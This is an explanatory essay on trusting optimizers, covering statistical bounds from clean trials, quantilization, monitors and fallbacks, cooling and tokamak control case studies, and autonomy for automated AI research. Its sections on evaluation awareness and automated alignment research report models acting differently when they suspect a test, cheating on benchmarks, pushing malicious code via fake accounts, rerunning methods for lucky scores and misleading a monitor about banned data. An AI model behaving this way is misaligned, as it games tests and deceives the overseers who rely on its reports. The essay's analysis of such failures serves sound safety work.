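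The reason is that if we remove each trial in turn, its surprise is new to the other 399 in only 12 cases, or 3 percent. Because 12 is a small count, the estimate could easily be off by a third, and it doesn't measure how harmful a new surprise would be. Four hundred trials without a serious failure put an upper bound of 0.75 percent on the rate of serious failures the developer can recognize, but 3 percent of future trials may bring something that nobody has assessed.

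### Why a stronger search cancels the result

Both calculations assume that future trials come from the same distribution as past ones, but an optimizer can change that distribution. Suppose one permitted option in 10,000 is defective but scores higher than every sound option. A tester who picks options at random will rarely find one, but an optimizer that examines N random options will return a defective one with probability 1 − 0.9999^N.

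| Options examined | Chance of returning a defective one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

Testing the options an optimizer chooses is better than testing random ones, but the results apply only to the amount of search tested. Suppose one option in 10,000 crosses the boundary, and the optimizer chooses such an option whenever it finds one. If it examines 100 options per run, there is a 37 percent chance that a hundred runs will all be clean. If a developer then gives it enough computing power to examine 10,000 options per run, most runs will fail.

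More capable models don't always reach the limit sooner. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. But a developer still has to measure the limit for each new model or search method, and restart the count of clean trials from zero.

### Models that suspect a test

Trials can also be unrepresentative because the system recognizes them, which AI agents can do but a program that only adjusts temperatures can't. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which, in 96 percent of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

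Anthropic measured, more narrowly, whether the suspicion shaped a concrete choice. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript. The judge found that it did in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's system card and complains that the card gives little idea of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

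A small experiment suggests that telling a model its task is part of a benchmark can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only this task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

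A run of clean trials can be much weaker evidence if the agent suspected it was being tested. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 trials but says it suspects a test in 96 percent of them. If only the other 40 resemble real use, the upper bound on its failure rate is 7.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The agent may have suspected a test in some of those 40 too, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 didn't always state its suspicion.

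This count is pessimistic, since a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Bad behavior deserves more weight than good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, because models have attacked real systems while describing them as simulations. Good behavior is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

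A developer can measure part of the effect by running the same trials with and without a line like peralice's. If the failure rate changes, the rate without the line is the safer estimate, though it may still be too low.

### From the first test to a stated risk

The cooling plant is an example, again with invented numbers. The owner allows water at 6 to 8°C. Each night the AI simulates schedules for the next day and picks the one that uses the least electricity in the plant.

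The engineers start by testing 200 variations of a winning schedule, changing the sensor readings by up to 0.3°C and the weather forecast by up to 2°C. Electricity use barely changes, but in 14 cases a top-floor room gets warmer than 25°C. So they lower the AI's limit to 24.5°C.

The engineers then rescore the winning solution with a second model, which another team fitted to two years of meter readings. The simulator predicted a saving of 220 kWh a day, but the second model predicts 170. The engineers look for conditions where the two predictions differ more and find them on warm, wet nights, when the simulator predicts 55 percent indoor humidity and the second model predicts 66 percent. Measurements in the rooms on such nights show 64 percent, so the engineers correct the simulator and add a humidity limit of 60 percent.

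Next they run the AI in the building, with an operator approving each schedule, and vary the search effort from day to day, using each level for 20 days in total. The held-out measure is the electricity use of the whole building, including the tenants' meters, which the AI can't read.

| Schedules simulated per night | Predicted saving in the plant | Measured saving in the building |
|---|---|---|
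| 100 | 120 kWh a day | 100 kWh a day |
| 1,000 | 180 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 260 | 90 |

Each measured saving has a standard error of 15 kWh, so the fall from 150 to 90 is unlikely to be due to chance. At the highest effort, the AI has begun to shift electricity use to the tenants' fans. If the engineers added the tenants' meters to the score, they would need a different held-out measure. They fix the search at 1,000 schedules.

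Finally, the engineers run the plant at that setting for 300 days, still with an operator, and change nothing. No room breaks its temperature or humidity limit. Hot and wet spells last several days, so they count the period as only 100 independent trials, which gives a bound of 3 percent on the chance of a breach per trial. Four kinds of surprise, including a stuck valve, occur once each. By the Good–Turing estimate, a new kind should turn up about once in 75 days (4/300).

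The engineers are now 95 percent confident that a room will go outside its limits on fewer than 3 percent of days, or about 11 days a year. This assumes water at 6 to 8°C, 1,000 schedules a night, the present software and tenants, and weather like that of the trial. The owner may well accept that many uncomfortable days.

That figure doesn't cover bacteria in the cooling tower. The laboratory tested the water only ten times during the trial, and for so few tests the exact formula gives a bound of 26 percent for each monthly test. Ten clean results are far too few for a hazard that could kill people.

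## Keeping the optimizer inside its limits and deciding how much autonomy to give

At one laboratory test a month, the owner of the cooling plant would need about 25 years of clean results to be confident that the chance of a bad bacteria test is at most 1 percent. When testing can't settle a risk in a reasonable time, the developer can restrict the optimizer instead. Restrictions inside the search change which option it returns, while restrictions outside it block a bad option or limit the damage.

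### Limits inside the search

A *trust region* limits how far each new option may be from the last one that somebody tested. After each step, the developer calculates

ρ = measured improvement / predicted improvement.

Under a common rule, the permitted step doubles when ρ is above 0.75 and halves when it is below 0.25. Suppose a model predicts that a small change of shape will make a bracket 5 percent stiffer, and a test shows 4.6 percent. Then ρ is 0.92, and the next change may be twice as large. If the model predicts 10 percent for that change and the test shows 2 percent, ρ is 0.2, so the designer goes back to the previous bracket and tries a smaller step. The method checks only what the test measures, so a bracket could get stiffer as predicted while its fatigue life fell at every step.

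The developer can also let the optimizer leave the model's validity range but charge it for doing so. The score becomes

S(x) − λ d(x),

where d(x) is how far option x lies outside the range and λ is the price per unit of distance. If the price is too low, the optimizer will pay it. Suppose the cooling model predicts that each degree above 8°C saves 60 kWh a day. With λ at 50, warmer water still raises the score by 10 per degree. A price of 70 would stop this, but the figure of 60 comes from conditions where the model is unreliable, and a larger error could outbid any fixed price. A hard limit at 8°C doesn't have this weakness.

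A *pessimistic model* lowers the scores of unfamiliar options. One way to build it is to train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. The optimizer then maximizes

μ − α σ,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread between the networks, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose one schedule has a predicted saving of 220 kWh with a spread of 60, and another has 180 with a spread of 10. With α = 1, their scores are 160 and 170, so the more familiar schedule wins. But networks with the same data can also share an error, and then they will agree on a wrong answer.

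### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that works even if the developer doesn't know where the score is wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an AI whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution D of options, such as the schedules that experienced operators would write. It ranks these options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

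Confining the choice to that fraction multiplies the probability of any option by at most 1/q. If H is the harm an option does, and H is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can do at most 100 times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution. Suppose again that one option in 10,000 is defective and outscores every sound one. An optimizer that examines 100,000 options will almost certainly return a defective one. The quantilizer returns one with probability 0.0001/0.01, or 1 percent, however much computing power it has. Lowering q to 0.0001 removes this protection, because the probability rises to 100 percent.

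This lowers performance less than one might expect. If scores are normally distributed, an option from the top 1 percent scores on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of a thousand. A developer can get the same cap on harm by drawing 100 options from D and taking the best, since that also makes no option more than 100 times as likely as it is under D.

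The cap is useful only if schedules from the trusted distribution do so little harm on average that 100 times as much would be acceptable. If the operators' schedules cause $2 of damage a night on average, the cap is $200 a night, far more than the electricity saved is likely to be worth. The actual damage would reach $200 only if all the harmful schedules were in the top 1 percent.

The cap also assumes that an option does the same harm when the quantilizer picks it as when it is drawn from the trusted distribution, D. A schedule that is harmless on one night may let bacteria grow if the plant runs it every night. Making successive choices separately also weakens the cap. If the system quantilizes three steps separately, a sequence of three can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as under D. Ranking whole sequences and sampling once keeps the factor at 100.

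*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but asks where trusted distributions come from. The usual source is human behavior. According to *When to use quantilization*, people who write a score may forget some failures, but they shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make. This is plausible for operators with years of experience, but less so for a new kind of task, where there is no record to copy.

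Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether weaker optimization is worth the lost performance, because it restricts all planning, not just the dangerous kind. The paper is more favorable to training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, which doesn't reward exploits that take many steps to work. The objection to weaker optimization is strongest for general-purpose AI, whose buyers want the most capable system available. The owner of a cooling plant can more easily accept a slightly smaller saving.

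### Limits around the search

A hard bound holds regardless of what the optimizer computes. Factory controllers have long worked within such bounds, as Jordan Reynolds pointed out in the reply to *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. The bound should be built into equipment or software that the optimizer can't change.

A monitor needs the same separation, along with its own sensors. If it reads the same faulty thermometer as the optimizer, it will miss the same error. When it finds a problem, it should hand over to a fallback, usually a simple controller that people already trust. For this to work,

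detection time + response time < time until lasting harm.

Suppose a server room overheats 15 minutes after its cooling fails. If a monitor checks the cooling every five minutes and the fallback takes four minutes, there are at least six minutes to spare. A monthly test for bacteria is too infrequent if they can multiply within days, well before the next test.

Rollout speed determines how many buildings an error reaches before anyone notices it. If a fault takes ten days to show, a controller installed in 200 buildings on the same day can harm all of them, while starting with one building limits the harm to that building. The developer should also test whether a change can be reversed before relying on reversal, since restoring the old settings won't undo damage such as a damp wall.

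### Data-center cooling: from advice to direct control

In 2016, the AI that now cools Google's data centers only recommended settings, which operators checked and carried out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the load across more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and the operators asked whether the AI could save as much energy without that work.

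By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions, and discards any action whose effects it predicts with low confidence. It checks the best remaining action against the operators' safety constraints, and the local control system then checks that action against its own constraints. A person who spent one minute on each of the 288 daily decisions would need almost five hours a day.

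Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and it switches off automatically if the constraints are breached. The ordinary rules then take over gradually, to avoid a sudden change in the plant. Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

Savings grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. These savings are measured against performance before AI control, so other improvements in those months may account for part of the gain. The AI surprised operators by using winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate project in which an AI learned within a few hours to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor.

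### Trials in two commercial sites

A data center needs a fairly steady amount of cooling, but a commercial building's needs change with the number of people inside. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Google's method to a university campus and to a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the AI compared about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten networks predicted the results, and the AI usually chose the combination with the lowest pessimistic estimate of energy use. In 5 percent of decisions, it tried a promising combination with uncertain results to gather data.

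At each site, the AI and a rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the complex. This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with the past, particularly because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand. But the AI's score counted only the chiller plant's energy, so the AI would not have been penalized for raising electricity use elsewhere in the buildings.

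The AI could always obey the 59 constraints on its settings. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, which it could only predict, and it met those about as often as the rule-based controller did. Writing the constraints was difficult because the building managers could recognize bad situations but had never had to list them all. Some constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so the AI handed control back. Others forbade useful actions that the rule-based controller was taking.

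In the most instructive failure, the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and other conditions while ignoring the settings, because the old controller had made nearly the same choices throughout the historical data. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing a setting. Pessimism presumably could not have helped, since networks that all ignore a setting don't disagree about its effect.

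Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. For example, running two chillers at low demand should use more energy than running one. They then gave each network fewer inputs and trained only on data from the AI's own control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. They accepted less accurate predictions to get a model that responded to the settings.

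Sensors drifted too. At one point a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for poor calibration, which it was if the main sensor was right. But if that sensor was reading low, the AI was supplying water that was too warm while appearing to obey the limit.

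Fixed rules, rather than the networks, decided how many chillers ran, because chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks had a horizon of only 15 minutes. After the AI lost control for any reason, a person at Trane, the company that managed the building controls, had to switch it back on.

The method has apparently not spread as fast as the savings might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence for commercial buildings as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues had warned that each new site needed a lot of engineering. Jim Gao, who worked on Google's system, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control of cooling plants.

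### Plasma control in a tokamak

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the 19 magnet coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second, too fast for a person to approve each action.

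The network learned in a simulator that was accurate for some plasma states and poor for others. Training might have found high scores in the poorly modeled states, so Degrave and colleagues designed the rewards to discourage those states and ended any training run that crossed certain limits. They also varied uncertain properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, so that the network's performance wouldn't depend on one exact value. The network then produced a range of plasma shapes on the real machine without further training, and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

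Failures in these experiments also had limited consequences. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed over control at a set moment, and a TCV plasma lasts only a few seconds. Losing control usually ruins just one experiment. In a tokamak large enough for a power plant, a sudden loss of the plasma could damage the machine.

A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey and colleagues, 2023), improved plasma shape accuracy by up to 65 percent and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to work on controlling SPARC, a more powerful tokamak then under construction. The TCV results support the training method, but SPARC's limits and fallback need separate evidence because its plasma will store far more energy.

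### Four levels of autonomy

The developer has to weigh the evidence that the problem is closed, the strength of the optimizer, the worst outcome, how quickly somebody would detect an error, and whether anyone could reverse it. The developer can't simply add these up, because excellent evidence about room temperatures doesn't make up for the risk of a fatal infection that nobody would notice for a month.

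| Level | What the person does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Decides what to do, using the advice as one input | Evidence of closure is weak and a mistake could be severe |
| Approval of each change | Accepts or rejects a specific change | A reviewer can recognize a bad change and has time to look |
| Autonomy within bounds | Sets the limits and watches for breaches | The problem is closed inside the limits, and errors are reversible in time |
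| Full autonomy | Sets the task | An exact check covers what matters, or the worst outcome is trivial |

Approval is worth its cost when

p × r × L > c,

where p is the chance that a change is harmful, r is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $5, catches half of the harmful changes, and each of those would cost $10,000. After 300 independent trials without a failure, p could still be 1 percent. The review would then save up to $50 per change, so it should stay. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound on p falls to 0.1 percent and the review only just pays for itself.

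The calculation is no use for losses that money can't repair. It also depends heavily on r. If reviewers can't tell a good change from a bad one, r is close to zero, and their approval provides almost no protection.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes similar distinctions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) grades AI by how authority is divided between person and machine. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with one, and Level 3 makes decisions and acts by itself. Within Level 3, EASA separates systems that a person can override from those that nobody can override. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and only for models that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications.

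Under August 2025 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on AI-enabled devices, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* for changing a medical device after approval. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

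EASA's levels help decide who acts, and the FDA's plan is a good model for deciding which future versions can act without a new review. The cooling AI in the commercial trials retrained its networks every day, so an approval of one fixed version would have been out of date within a day. A plan like the FDA's could let it retrain as long as each new version passed the one-setting-at-a-time tests, and require a new decision before it used warmer water or searched harder.

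### Proofs, processor code and the cooling plant

| | Proof search | Processor-code tuning | Cooling plant | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of closure | Exact for a given statement | Good for tested outputs | Good for temperature at 6 to 8°C, poor for bacteria | Good for some benchmarks, poor for safety overall |
| Optimizer strength | Very high | High | Modest | High and rising |
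| Worst outcome | A correct proof of the wrong statement | Corrupted results or leaked secrets | Fatal infections | Developers trust a dangerous model |
| Detection | Seconds for a bad proof | Seconds to months | Minutes for temperature, up to a month for bacteria | Days, or too late |
| Reversal | Easy | Easy, except for leaks | Easy, except for illness | Hard after wide release |

Proof search can have full autonomy if it runs on an isolated computer and a sound kernel checks every proof. A person still has to approve the formal statement. Publication also needs a separate decision, because a correct proof that a widely used cipher is weak could do harm. If the kernel had a bug, or the agent could modify the checker, each result would need approval until a second kernel had confirmed the proofs.

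For processor code, the optimizer can search by itself within bounds, but a person should approve each program before it goes into service, mainly because code verifiers have been faulty in the past. The bounds should include running on a machine with no network connection and keeping the reference answers in separate memory. The developer can then run the old and new programs side by side on a small share of real work. If a machine-checked proof showed that a numerical program gives the right output for every input, and the program handled no secrets, the optimizer could also release it within bounds without a person's approval. Code that handles passwords or keys should still get human review unless the proof also covers timing and the erasure of data.

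The cooling AI can control the pumps, the number of chillers and the chilled water on its own, within limits of 6 to 8°C for the water and 1,000 schedules a night. It should only advise on the tower water setting, because the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease grow in warm water and the laboratory tests are slow. Continuous measurement of disinfectant, with an alarm and an automatic fallback, could justify letting the AI control the tower water within limits too, if specialists confirmed that the measurement gave enough warning. After new tenants, a new software version or a stronger search, every schedule for the whole plant would need approval again. In a hospital, where an infection is more likely to kill, the owner should demand more evidence before granting any autonomy.

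### Automated AI research

AI companies hope that AI agents can do much of the research needed to make later models safe. Part of that research consists of improving a measured score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

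For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The score combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. A model that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 percent.

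Chen and colleagues put many limits on this search. The agents had no access to the test examples and no information about a held-out benchmark. A monitor read their code before each run, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved the held-out results, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat the best ideas from experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the top score would have been about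 2.6 standard errors too high, so the held-out results are more convincing than the winning scores.

The check on general ability could miss a loss of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. The score the agents were improving barely reflected this loss.

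Monitoring afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method to get a luckier result, deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. In others, the agent tried to mislead the monitor about banned training data. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners came from cheating, but they say their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

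A further experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's score on simulated conversations to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This result is impressive, but the method still depends on tests that people already know how to write, and there might not be one for a new or rare failure.

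Choosing what to research is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

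One reader of *TASTE* fairly objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Better conditions might raise both scores. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement of proposals.

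Models did better at a related skill in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which gave them eight fixed problems in AI research and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. A separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed about 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models therefore seem to be much better at pursuing a set problem than at judging which safety problem deserves the effort. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) divides the work accordingly, giving agents the tasks with a clear number to improve and leaving people to choose those numbers.

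*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated alignment projects, suggests that having people approve the conclusions would be weak protection if agents did everything else. Each run produced a couple of hundred code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and the scores often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research of this kind could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

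The amount of autonomy therefore has to vary by task, even within one domain. Agents can work autonomously within bounds on measurable failures in small, isolated models, with hidden tests and a compute limit. A person should approve the choice of scores. A person should also approve any training method before it is used in a public model, after checking abilities that the scores leave out. Agents should only advise on which research matters most and whether a new model is safe to release.

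If agents agreed with experts on several hundred new proposals about as often as experts agree with each other, that would be a reason to let the agents choose small projects. Letting them judge safety would need a harder test, in which researchers secretly planted serious flaws in finished studies and the agents found nearly all of them. If a cheating method reached the reported results, or an agent learned to avoid the monitor, that would be a reason to go back to approving each experiment, even on the measurable tasks.
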